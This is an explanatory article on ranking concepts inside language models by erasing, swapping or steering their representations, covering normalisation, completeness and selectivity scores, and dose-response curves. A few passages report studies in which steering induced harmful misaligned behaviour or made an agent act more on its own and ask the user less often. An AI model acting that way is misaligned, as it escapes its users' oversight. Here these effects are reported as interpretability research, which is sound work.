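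Gelman uses two standard deviations because a yes-or-no variable with an even split has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two of them equal the full change from no to yes. Similarly, for a two-class concept such as singular or plural subjects, two standard deviations of the label equal a full swap if half of all subjects are singular, but only 0.6 of a swap if 90 per cent are. Gelman suggests that this smaller comparison may be reasonable for rare categories, since a full swap could overstate their importance.

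Gelman credits Bring with identifying another problem, which arises when predictors are correlated. A regression coefficient describes a change in one predictor while the others stay fixed, but the usual standard deviation includes variation that the predictor shares with the others. This shared variation accounts for the difference between the standard deviation of 1.41 and the whitened unit of 1 in the four-point example. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, agrees with Bring and finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the many importance measures in use.

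*Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models* (2005) adds that standardising makes units comparable only if one standard deviation of one variable is equivalent to one of another. It proposes dividing instead by a "relevant range", which the researcher has to justify for each variable. For grammatical number, a natural candidate is the distance between the average singular and average plural representations. An intervention of that size has the same meaning in any collection of texts, whatever the proportion of plurals, as long as the two averages do not change.

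Suppose that in ordinary text the coordinate for concept A has a standard deviation of 4 and the coordinate for concept B has one of 2. A push of one standard deviation then gives a divergence of 0.16 for A and 0.10 for B, so A again ranks first. Erasure, which sets a coordinate to its average, gives the same order. It moves each representation by its distance from that average. If the sensitivity is the same in every context and the edits are small, the average divergence is half the coordinate's variance times vᵀGv, which is again 0.16 for A and 0.10 for B. The total effect of a small erasure is thus the sensitivity multiplied by the coordinate's natural spread, and dividing by edit size removes the spread.

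If the experimenter switches to texts in which A's coordinate has a standard deviation of 3, the divergence for A falls to 0.09 and B ranks above A, even though the model and its sensitivity to both concepts are unchanged. A critic of standardising can say this shows that the ranking depends on the texts as well as the model. A defender can reply that this is the right result if the question is how much would be lost without each concept, because losing the ability to detect a concept matters little when that concept rarely varies in the model's inputs.

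Both have a point, because they answer different questions. Grömping describes Achen's distinction between theoretical importance, which the raw coefficient measures if the variable has a natural scale, and dispersion importance, which the standardised coefficient measures. Achen thought dispersion importance was seldom of interest, but in an audit it often is, because the auditor cares about the inputs the model will actually receive, with their natural spread. Theoretical importance is more useful for steering.

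When edits are small enough for the local formula to hold, researchers can publish the sensitivity and the natural spread separately, so readers can see which of the two produced a ranking. Neither number predicts the total effect of a large erasure such as INLP's, so researchers can learn what the model loses only by measuring it directly.

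## How does the number of classes affect the comparison?

A concept with more classes tends to look more important, even if the model doesn't rely on it more. Erasing it usually means removing more dimensions and more information, and an iterative method such as INLP usually needs more iterations before it stops. The number of classes also affects the scores researchers use to check whether an edit worked.

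Whoever labels the data decides how many classes there are. Petrov, Das and McDonald (2011) list 25 collections of annotated text in *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset*, with tag sets ranging from 11 parts of speech (Russian) to 294 (one of the Chinese collections). They call it "vacuous" to say that tagging is harder in one language than another when the tag sets are not comparable. English alone has a standard set of 45 tags, an older simplification with 17, and their own set of 12. Linearly erasing a concept with k classes needs at most k − 1 dimensions, so erasing part of speech from the same English model takes up to 44, 16 or 11 dimensions, depending on the tag set.

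### Entropy and the majority baseline

The information in a label is its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of tokens in class i. Entropy is highest, at log₂ k bits, when all k classes are equally common. Elazar and colleagues did not publish entropies for their BERT concepts, but they published the share of the most common class, which bounds the entropy. For a given share, entropy is lowest when as many other classes as possible are as common as that class and any leftover tokens fall in one more class. It is highest when all the other classes split the remaining tokens evenly.

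| | Classes | log₂ k (bits) | Most common class (%) | Possible entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 5.49 | 13.22 | 2.98–5.30 |
| Dependency labels | 41 | 5.36 | 11.44 | 3.16–5.23 |
| Named entities | 19 | 4.25 | 86.09 | 0.58–1.16 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 3.58 | 31.76 | 1.78–3.26 |
| Phrase beginnings | 2 | 1.00 | 59.25 | 0.98 |

Named entities have more classes than coarse part of speech but less entropy, because one named-entity label covers 86 per cent of the tokens. They may even have less entropy than phrase beginnings, which have only two classes.

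The share of the most common class is also the majority baseline, the accuracy of a probe that always guesses that class. INLP stops once a new probe scores within one point of this baseline. For named entities, the first probe scored 93.5 per cent, only 7.4 points above the baseline, so INLP can stop with up to 13 per cent of that margin left. For fine part of speech, the first probe was 76.3 points above the baseline, so INLP can stop with up to 1.3 per cent left. Relative to the margin, the stopping rule is therefore about ten times stricter for fine part of speech.

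### A finer labelling never needs a smaller edit

Coarse and fine part of speech are a good test case because the fine tag determines the coarse one. Petrov and colleagues defined each of their 12 coarse tags by listing which of the 45 fine tags belong to it. For example, seven fine tags become "verb", including those for past-tense verbs, present participles and modals such as "can".

Suppose an edit has linearly erased the fine tags. By the equal-means theorem, every fine tag z then has the same mean representation, μ. The mean for a coarse tag c is a weighted average over the fine tags it contains:

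E[x | c] = Σ P(z | c) · E[x | z] = Σ P(z | c) · μ = μ

The weights P(z | c) add up to 1, so every coarse tag also has the mean μ. By the same theorem, no linear probe can now predict the coarse tags better than a constant guess.

Any edit that erases the fine tags also erases the coarse ones. The smallest edit that erases the coarse tags therefore can't be larger than the smallest edit that erases the fine tags, whether we measure size by rank or by any measure of distance.

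Erasing the coarse tags, however, can leave the fine ones readable. Suppose four classes of words are equally common, and every word in a class has the same two-dimensional representation: (2, 1) for singular nouns, (2, −1) for plural nouns, (−2, 1) for present-tense verbs and (−2, −1) for past-tense verbs. Setting the first coordinate to 0 hides the difference between nouns and verbs. This edit has a rank of 1 and a size of 4, but the second coordinate still separates singular from plural nouns. Hiding all four classes requires setting both coordinates to 0, an edit with a rank of 2 and a size of 5.

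If the model uses only the first coordinate, both erasures do the same damage. If it also uses the second, for example to choose between "is" and "are", erasing the fine labels does more damage. Two experimenters studying the same model could then report different effects for "part of speech" because one had more detailed labels. In BERT, erasing the fine tags always lowered accuracy more than erasing the coarse ones, whichever method the experimenters used.

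The larger effect makes sense because fine tags include tense and number, which are both useful for predicting words. But it makes part of speech hard to compare with a concept whose labels may be less detailed, such as named entities. In the extreme case, every word in BERT's vocabulary could have its own class. Erasing that "concept" would remove the word's identity, and would probably have the largest effect of all.

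The proof concerns only the size of the edit, and a larger edit usually, but not necessarily, does more damage. It also requires each fine tag to determine the coarse one. The 45-tag set has a single tag for "to", whether it is a preposition ("to Paris") or marks an infinitive ("to run"), and Petrov and colleagues count both as particles. If a coarse scheme instead called the first a preposition, erasing the fine tags might not erase that distinction.

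### Dividing by classes, dimensions or bits

Dividing the total effect by the number of classes, k, is the simplest correction, but it penalises concepts with few classes. If each dimension of a minimal erasure contributes the same effect e, the total effect is (k − 1)e, and dividing by k leaves 0.5e for two classes and 0.98e for 45.

Dividing by k − 1 removes that bias, and this small change can alter a ranking. In the 2025 re-run of the BERT experiment, dividing the accuracy drops from mean projection by k puts fine part of speech slightly ahead of coarse, but dividing them by k − 1 puts coarse ahead, by 0.66 points to 0.65. However, k − 1 is only the maximum number of dimensions the class means can span. In the example with four kinds of word, they span two instead of three.

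Both divisors also count every class equally, but Elazar and colleagues found that erasing a concept can affect some classes much more than others. When they erased coarse part of speech from the representations of blanked-out words, BERT's accuracy fell by 77.7 points on particles and 73.7 on conjunctions, but only 8.7 on nouns and 6.9 on numerals. They suggest that part of speech matters more for classes with a small, fixed vocabulary. After the erasure, BERT often replaced words from these classes with nouns or verbs, in one case predicting "rotate" instead of "and".

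Entropy at least accounts for how common each class is, so adding a very rare class barely changes it. There is also a theoretical argument for dividing the effect by entropy. If an ideal predictor loses access to a label, its predictions change by an average KL divergence of at most the label's entropy, H, because the label carries no more information than that. The effect divided by entropy would then be the share of the label's information that the predictor had been using.

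In BERT, however, the "share" can exceed 100 per cent. Erasing named entities caused a KL divergence of 1.24, while the entropy of those labels is at most 1.16 bits, or 0.81 nats, so the divergence is larger in either unit. An ideal predictor would adjust to the loss of the label, but BERT processes the edited representation as it would an unedited one. The edit may also have removed other information.

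Dividing by entropy would also change how named entities compare with coarse part of speech. In the original experiment, erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy three times as much as erasing named entities. Per bit, the drop is between 9.9 and 18.0 points for coarse part of speech and between 9.3 and 18.7 for named entities, so either could have the larger drop per bit.

Meaningless labels also change the result for all three divisors. Suppose a concept has 12 classes and 3 bits of entropy, and erasing it lowers accuracy by 30 points. Splitting each class into "heads" and "tails" by a coin toss for every token gives 24 classes and 4 bits. The two halves of each class have the same mean, so the smallest erasure and its effect stay the same. But the accuracy drop per class falls from 2.5 to 1.25 points, the drop per dimension from 2.7 to 1.3, and the drop per bit from 10 to 7.5.

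One way to avoid this is to divide by the information that a probe can read from the representation, which is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of the trained probe, both in bits. Belrose and colleagues use this quantity in *LEACE* to define what erasure should remove. The random split would add nothing to this divisor, because no probe can predict a coin toss. But the divisor counts every bit equally, and the results for particles and nouns suggest that some bits matter far more than others.

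### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues use validation probes to measure whether an edit had its intended effect. They train these probes on different data from the probes that produce the edit, and never on edited representations. Each validation probe returns a probability for every class.

Completeness measures how close those probabilities are to a goal. For a swap, the goal is a probability of 1 for the new value. For an erasure, it is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k. The gap is the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

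For a swap, completeness is 1 − TV, which is simply the probability that the probe gives to the new value. For an erasure it is

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV

The factor k/(k − 1) is needed because a distribution over k classes can be at most 1 − 1/k from uniform. With this factor, an edit that leaves the probe completely certain of one class scores 0 regardless of the number of classes, whereas without it the same edit would score 0.5 for a two-class concept and 0.1 for a ten-class one.

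Suppose that after an erasure the probe still gives 75 per cent to one class. With two classes, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so TV is 0.25 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. With ten classes and the other 25 per cent spread evenly, TV is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, and completeness is 1 − (10/9) × 0.65, or about 0.28. The score is lower because an even split gives each of ten classes 10 per cent, which is much further from 75 per cent than the 50 per cent it gives each of two. If the remaining 25 per cent all went to one of the other nine classes, completeness would be about 0.11.

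The uniform goal matters most for concepts with one very common class. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, 69.8 per cent of subjects are singular, so a probe that fell back on the label frequencies would give the erasure a completeness of 0.60. For named entities in the BERT experiment, the same behaviour would give at most 0.15. Canby and colleagues chose the uniform goal because the model under study is not retrained on the edited representations, so it cannot learn from them which class is most common. They would use the label frequencies instead if the aim were to hide a protected attribute from future classifiers.

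Selectivity measures how little the edit changes other concepts. It is 1 − TV/m, averaged over those concepts, where TV measures how much the edit changes the validation probe's output and m is the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, or 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness near zero, so its reliability is also near zero.

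Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT's last layer. The target concept was the subject's grammatical number, and the other concept was the grammatical number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They report each method at the dose that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
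| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but pushes each representation to the other side of the probes' dividing lines instead of removing the directions. The two methods therefore find the same information in the model, yet AlterRep scores 1.00 for completeness and INLP scores 0.33. For a two-class concept, 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the values a probability of about 83 per cent on average.

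The low scores may not mean that the erasures failed. No real sentence has a nullified number, so the validation probes weren't trained on anything like an erased representation, and their confidence on erased representations may not reflect what BERT can still use. Canby and colleagues raise this possibility. The scores also depend on the type of validation probe. The table uses nonlinear probes, and with linear ones both erasures had higher completeness and lower selectivity.

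A follow-up, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), applies the same scores to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and proposes a swap called HDMI that needs no probe. HDMI moves the representation in the direction that most raises the model's score for the desired word, such as "are", relative to its score for the original word, such as "is". On the collection of sentences Canby and colleagues used, HDMI's reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep.

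HDMI would be a poor choice for ranking concepts by their effect on the output, because it is designed to produce that effect. It could change "is" to "are" even in a model that never used grammatical number to choose between them. Khorasani and colleagues evaluated it only with validation probes. They tested no erasures, so their study doesn't show whether erasures also have low completeness in models newer than BERT. The target concepts in both their study and the BERT study all had two values, so neither study shows how the number of classes affects the scores.

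### Should concepts be compared only at equal completeness?

Unequal completeness can distort a ranking. If an edit changes concept A thoroughly and concept B only partly, B's measured effect will be too small. In BERT, most methods lowered task accuracy more as their reliability rose, which Canby and colleagues attribute largely to completeness. Using the same method for both concepts does not guarantee equal completeness. In Pythia-70M, Khorasani and colleagues found that AlterRep had a completeness of 0.96 on a test of subject–verb agreement but 0.50 on a test of gender. In Llama, the scores were 0.98 and 1.00.

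Since every method has an adjustable dose, an experimenter could tune each edit until all concepts reach the same completeness before comparing effects, but different amounts of information may remain. At a completeness of 0.5, with the remaining probability spread evenly, the probe gives the most likely class 75 per cent with two classes, 55 per cent with ten and 51 per cent with 45. These distributions contain 0.19, 0.90 and 1.82 bits more information than a uniform guess.

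Two edits with equal completeness can still differ in selectivity. Raising the dose generally raises completeness and lowers selectivity, so a concept that is hard to change will need an edit that disturbs other concepts more. Some of the measured effect then comes from those other concepts. Matching selectivity as well would help, but there may be no dose at which both scores match. Selectivity also depends on the number of classes, through m. If the probe for the other concept starts out undecided, m is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten, so a shift of 0.25 gives a selectivity of 0.50 with two classes and 0.72 with ten.

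Matching concepts on completeness is much better justified near a completeness of 1. At 1, the probe's output matches the goal exactly, whatever the number of classes, and no concept is left partly changed. In the BERT tests, only a swap came close to this level. An experimenter using only INLP or RLACE would have to compare concepts at around 0.3, where a small difference in what remains of each concept could still matter a great deal. Even at 1, the comparison also needs selectivity, which measures how much else the edit changed.

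### Swapping one named value for another

Swapping between two named values gives every concept the same kind of contrast. The experimenter measures how much the output changes when a noun becomes a verb, rather than how much part of speech matters overall, and compares that with the change when a singular becomes a plural. Each contrast has two classes, whose means are joined by a single direction, so the edits can have the same rank and completeness is measured on the same scale.

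*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept on an image classifier as the average output when the concept has value a, minus the average output when it has value b. *CEBaB* (2022) does the same for text, using crowdsourced pairs of examples in which one concept changes from one value to another.

Named swaps also deal with the problem of coarse and fine labels. Changing a past-tense verb to a present-tense one changes only the fine tag, while changing a noun to a verb changes both the fine and coarse tags. The effects of these two swaps can be measured separately, which is impossible when a single erasure removes all 45 tags.

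In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test swaps on a similar pair of nested concepts, a city's country and continent. They give Llama2-7B a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of the representation with the value that part takes in a sentence about Tokyo. If the model outputs "Asia", that part encodes the continent. The objection about nullified values doesn't apply to this kind of swap, because the new value is one that a real input produces.

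Each swap gets two scores: how often it changes the attribute it targets, and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged. Swapping more dimensions generally raised the first score and lowered the second, so named swaps still need to be matched for rank. The second score is also hard to interpret when concepts are nested. A swap from France to Japan scores lower if the continent also changes, even though Japan is not in Europe. A swap from France to Germany avoids this problem because both countries are in Europe.

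*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that reuses this test for country, continent and language, addresses another effect of class count. Half of its questions are about the attribute that the swap targets, and half are about something else. An edit that does nothing is therefore right about half the time, however many values the attribute has. This holds only if the two cities in a swap differ in the target attribute. Two random cities are more likely to share a continent than a country, so with random pairs an edit that does nothing would score higher for continent than for country.

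Some pairs of values can't be swapped sensibly. Replacing "author" with "authors" works in almost any sentence, but replacing it with a verb usually makes the sentence ungrammatical. For such pairs, we have no real input from which to tell what the edited representation should look like, and there may be no right answer to check the output against.

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the effects for different pairs of classes. A concept with two classes has one pair, one with 12 has 66, and one with 45 has 990. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* uses the value the image already has as the base and averages over all the others. *CEBaB* has both an ordinary average and one based on absolute values. The ordinary average can hide an effect, because changes of +0.4 for one pair and −0.4 for another cancel out.

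The weight given to each pair of classes can also change the ranking. Suppose that swapping nouns and verbs has an effect of 30 points, verbs and adjectives 20, and nouns and adjectives 10. The plain average is 20. If 60 per cent of the words are nouns, 30 per cent verbs and 10 per cent adjectives, weighting each pair by the product of its two classes' shares gives an average of 24.4. A two-class concept with an effect of 22 would rank above part of speech by the plain average but below it by the weighted one.

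With a plain average over pairs, finer labels can even make a concept look less important. The seven verb tags in the 45-tag set form 21 pairs, and many of those swaps, such as past tense for past participle, may barely change the output. Each one counts as much as swapping a noun for a verb. An experimenter can avoid this by naming the pairs of interest in advance and reporting each effect separately, but this ranks individual contrasts and doesn't give part of speech as a whole a single rank.

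## Can concepts be ranked by their dose–response curves?

Dose–response curves can rank two concepts if their doses are in the same unit and one concept has the larger effect at every dose that leaves the output coherent. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the dose, but the extra measurements are still useful because they show where the order changes. They also distinguish a concept that needs only a small dose to have an effect from one that can have a large effect, which a measurement at a single dose can't do.

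### How to build a curve

For steering, the experimenter runs the same prompts at a series of multipliers, including zero, and records the effect each time. The useful range can start at 5 in one model and at 1,000 in another, so a short pilot run helps to find it. The experimenter also needs to measure whether the output is still coherent at each multiplier.

Erasure can be varied in dose by removing only a fraction of the concept's component. In Hao and Linzen's formula, this means raising α from 0 to 1, so a dose of 0.5 halves each coordinate. Raising α past 1 extends the curve from erasure to a mirror-image swap at 2. A newly trained probe can still detect a partially erased concept. At a dose of 0.9, for example, it can tell singular from plural even though their coordinates have shrunk from 3 and −3 to 0.3 and −0.3. But the model's later layers aren't retrained, so they receive a weaker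 signal than they did in training. The curve shows how strong that signal must be for those layers to use it.

The other option is to remove the concept's dimensions one at a time and plot the effect against the number removed. The curve then depends on the order of removal. INLP starts with the directions that its first probe finds, and removing the same dimensions in a random order would give a different curve. The two curves have to match only once all of those dimensions are gone.

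### What theory predicts for steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of the curve for a simplified language model. In this model, every token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept, and every context (the text so far) contains tokens of only one concept. The probability of the next token depends only on the context's concept, and each token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers in between. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. As usual, the steering vector is the average vector for contexts with the target concept minus the average for contexts without it.

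Steering with dose α then multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. M is positive for tokens that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

Suppose we steer towards joy, with two joyful tokens and invented figures. The table gives probabilities in per cent.

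| Dose | "joyful" (M = 3) | "happy" (M = 1) | All other tokens (M = 0) | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 67 | 33 |
| 2 | 72 | 12 | 16 | 84 |
| 3 | 97 | 2 | 1 | 99 |

The probability of "happy" doubles and then falls almost to zero, although "happy" belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with the dose and eventually exceeds the M of most tokens, so only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

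The concept's total probability keeps rising with the dose, following an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write it using the hyperbolic tangent of a quantity that depends on the dose and the context. One can write any probability using the hyperbolic tangent of half its log-odds, so the important result is that the target concept's probability never falls as the dose increases. Where the curve is steep depends on the context.

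Their third result is that the model's average loss grows with the square of the dose near zero, as the KL divergence does. This happens because a perfectly trained model has its lowest loss at a dose of zero. In a real transformer, the loss eventually levels off because the model rescales each representation to a standard size before using it. A large enough steering vector therefore drowns out everything else, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

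Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to models with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, lying and mathematics. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and the loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, had the predicted shape at doses near zero and at large doses. The sigmoid prediction was less reliable; they describe it as true more often than false, with cleaner curves for joy than for lying and poorer results in early layers.

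One exception to the sigmoid shape came from the measurement. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the language model judging the outputs had labelled as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of it. The original instructions also required the judge to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. The sigmoid therefore describes how often the concept turns up in the output, whether or not the output is usable.

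### Curves that peak, jump or only fall

In experiments that score how well an answer expresses a trait, the score often rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at multipliers from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Trait scores typically followed an inverted U, peaking at a low or moderate multiplier, while coherence fell throughout the range. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also reports a roughly single-peaked response.

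The ranking depends on how one summarises these curves. In Bas and Novak's dose sweep, stock characters such as pirates reached higher peaks than personality traits, but personality traits had the higher average score, at 90.8 out of 100 against 67.1. The curve also depends on how the experimenter built the vector. For a vegan persona, using more training examples raised the best dose.

Even within one model, concepts can have curves of different shapes. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model towards five traits while it worked as an agent on 50 tasks. It could search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help. Yap found three patterns:

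- An inverted U, for autonomy and deference. At a multiplier of 2, the autonomy vector raised the number of actions the model took on its own from 0.30 to 2.10 per task. Above 5, the model stopped producing any valid actions.
- A threshold, for eagerness to use tools. At a multiplier of 2, the share of tasks with no tool calls rose from 38 to 58 per cent. At 3, the model made 4.26 calls per task, compared with 1.34 before steering, and 88 per cent of them were web searches.
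- Pure suppression, for persistence and risk-taking. Stronger steering made the model ask the user less often, but no dose made it do anything else instead.

An experimenter who stopped at a multiplier of 2 would have concluded that the tool-use vector had the opposite of its intended effect. But Yap tested few multipliers besides 1, 2 and 3, so each curve has only a handful of points. Testing more multipliers might reveal a peak below 1 for the two traits that seem to have no peak.

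### Potency, efficacy and slope

If a curve rises to a plateau, we can summarise it with a four-parameter logistic function, which comes from pharmacology:

E(x) = E₀ + (Eₘₐₓ − E₀) · xⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + xⁿ)

Here x is the dose, E₀ is the response at dose zero, and Eₘₐₓ is the level the curve approaches at high doses. EC50 is the dose that produces half the maximum effect. The exponent n sets the slope, or how sharply the response rises around that dose. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose with n = 1, a ninefold increase with n = 2 and a threefold increase with n = 4. When E₀ is zero, this is the Hill function, which *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) uses for the effects of chemicals. According to that study, such functions generally can't capture responses that rise and then fall. For an inverted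 U, one can fit only the rising part.

A single measurement mixes potency and efficacy, but the dose–response curve has a parameter corresponding to each. The EC50 is the dose that produces half of the maximum effect, so a concept with a lower EC50 is more potent. Efficacy is the largest effect an intervention can produce while the output stays coherent. It equals the height of the fitted plateau only if the output is still coherent there.

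Suppose concept A has a maximum effect of 0.9 and an EC50 of 8, and concept B has a maximum of 0.5 and an EC50 of 2. Both curves start at zero and have an exponent of 2, so A's effect is 0.9x²/(64 + x²) and B's is 0.5x²/(4 + x²).

| Dose | Effect of A | Effect of B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
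| 16 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 1.46 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.70 |

B has the larger effect at doses below about 8.4, and A has the larger effect above that. We find the crossing by setting the two effects equal, which gives x² = 71, where x is the dose. B is more potent and A has the higher plateau, and no single number can represent both facts.

Ranking concepts by the area under the curve uses every dose, but the result still depends on the highest dose tested. B has the larger area up to a dose of 16 (6.6, against 6.4 for A), but A has the larger area up to 20 (9.4, against 8.5 for B). Plotting dose on a logarithmic scale, as pharmacologists usually do, gives more weight to low doses and so favours B.

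One concept ranks above another at every dose only if its curve is higher throughout. If both curves start at zero and have the same exponent, A leads B at every dose when it is at least as high on both Eₘₐₓ and Eₘₐₓ/EC50ⁿ, and strictly higher on one of them. Eₘₐₓ determines the order at very high doses, and Eₘₐₓ/EC50ⁿ determines it at very low ones. In the example, A does not lead at every dose because 0.9/64 is less than 0.5/4. If A's EC50 were 2.5 instead of 8, A would lead at every dose, even though B would still be more potent by the usual definition. If the exponents differ, the curve with the lower exponent always leads at small enough doses.

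Another common measure of potency is the smallest dose that produces a fixed effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used this measure to rank features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break representations down into thousands of separate directions. They steered with each feature at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this target, but 87 of them did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so most of the ranking consists of ties. The other 12 features would need a strength above 20, if they can reach the target at all.

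The ranking can also depend on the target effect. In the example with A and B, an effect of 0.1 takes a dose of 2.8 for A and 1 for B. An effect of 0.6 takes a dose of 11.3 for A, and B never reaches it. B ranks first for any target below 0.47, and A ranks first for any target above it.

### Coherence ceilings

The fitted plateau may lie at doses where the model produces nonsense. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from a Qwen model were coherent at a steering strength of 1, but only one showed the harmful behaviour under study. The share of coherent answers fell to 20 per cent at a strength of 3 and to 1 per cent at 5.

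The coherence ceiling is the highest dose that leaves the output coherent, and it can reverse a ranking by efficacy. If the ceiling is 8 for both A and B, the largest coherent effect is 0.45 for A and 0.47 for B. B then leads at every usable dose, and A never reaches the plateau of 0.9 that seemed to favour it.

The ceiling also differs between concepts, and the size of the push does not fully explain why. Yap compared each push with the typical size of the representation it changed. At a multiplier of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times that size, yet the model still produced valid actions in 74 per cent of the tasks. The deference vector was smaller, at 10.2 times, but the model produced no valid actions in any task. Yap concludes that coherence depends on the direction of a push as well as its length. The two vectors also acted at different layers, which may account for some of the difference.

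Researchers don't agree on what counts as incoherent, so ceilings from different studies are hard to compare. Yap counted tasks without tool calls, which made up 38 per cent of the total before any steering. Khan and colleagues discarded answers that were under five tokens long, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or were very improbable according to the unsteered model. When a study discards incoherent answers, the few left at a high dose may come from unusual prompts, so it is safer to publish the share of coherent answers at each dose beside the effect.

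The model's starting behaviour also limits efficacy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to make two models agree more with users' opinions. Qwen 3 32B already chose the agreeable answer 84 per cent of the time, so no vector could raise the rate by more than 16 percentage points. Measuring only increases will therefore make a concept that the model already expresses appear to have low efficacy.

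### The steerability slope

An older method summarises each curve by the slope of a straight line fitted to it. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 behaviours using multiple-choice questions with one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. They steered at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and, at each one, averaged the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other across questions. A behaviour's steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these seven averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used the same slope to rank 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B.

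The slope fully summarises a straight-line response, but the slope fitted to a curve depends on the range of doses. With these seven multipliers, the outermost pair accounts for 64 per cent of the slope when the response is straight, and the innermost pair for 7 per cent. If negative doses have equal and opposite effects to positive ones, the same method gives slopes of 0.049 for concept A and 0.086 for concept B with seven evenly spaced doses from −6 to 6. Doses from −24 to 24 give 0.039 for A and 0.026 for B, so the order reverses.

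This may matter less for the behaviours that Tan and colleagues studied. They chose logits partly because these should respond more linearly than probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1. They also repeated the analysis with other ranges of multipliers and found the same overall pattern.

A greater difficulty is that the slope is an average over inputs that may respond in opposite ways. For several behaviours, Tan and colleagues found that steering towards the behaviour had the opposite effect on nearly half of the inputs. A low slope can therefore mean that every input responds weakly or that strong responses cancel out. The slope also averages over the two directions of steering, which may not be equally easy. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers the style of generated prose, reports that making a calm passage stormier was easier than calming a stormy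 one.

Averaging can also mislead when we fit a curve. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) models steering with a separate threshold for each example, and points out that no single dose works for every example if the highest threshold is above the coherence ceiling. Suppose half the prompts switch their answers at a dose of 2 and the other half at 20. The average curve rises in two steps, and a logistic fit could put the EC50 at about 6, where no prompt changes its answer. Plotting each prompt's curve would reveal this.

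### Ratios that depend on the dose

The clearest evidence against comparing effects at one dose comes from *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), a study of whether steering works as well when a model acts as an agent as it does in ordinary chat. The agent prompt repeated the chat instruction word for word and added directions for using tools. Pinto steered each model towards or away from refusing requests, using the same vector in both settings and a wide range of doses.

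A common summary of such a comparison is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. A ratio above 1 seems to show that the agent setting amplifies steering, and a ratio below 1 that it weakens it. In all five cases where Pinto could score this ratio across doses, it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. The midpoint in the table is the EC50 of a fitted four-parameter logistic curve, and the log ratio is the natural logarithm of the agent midpoint divided by the chat midpoint. Pinto did not calculate the effect ratios for Gemma, which was added later.

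| Case | Range of effect ratios | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, towards refusal | 0.07–1.11 | 4.84 | 5.85 | +0.19 |
| OLMo-2-7B, away from refusal | 0.59–3.88 | 17.9 | 12.4 | −0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, towards refusal | 0.91–2.01 | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.01 |
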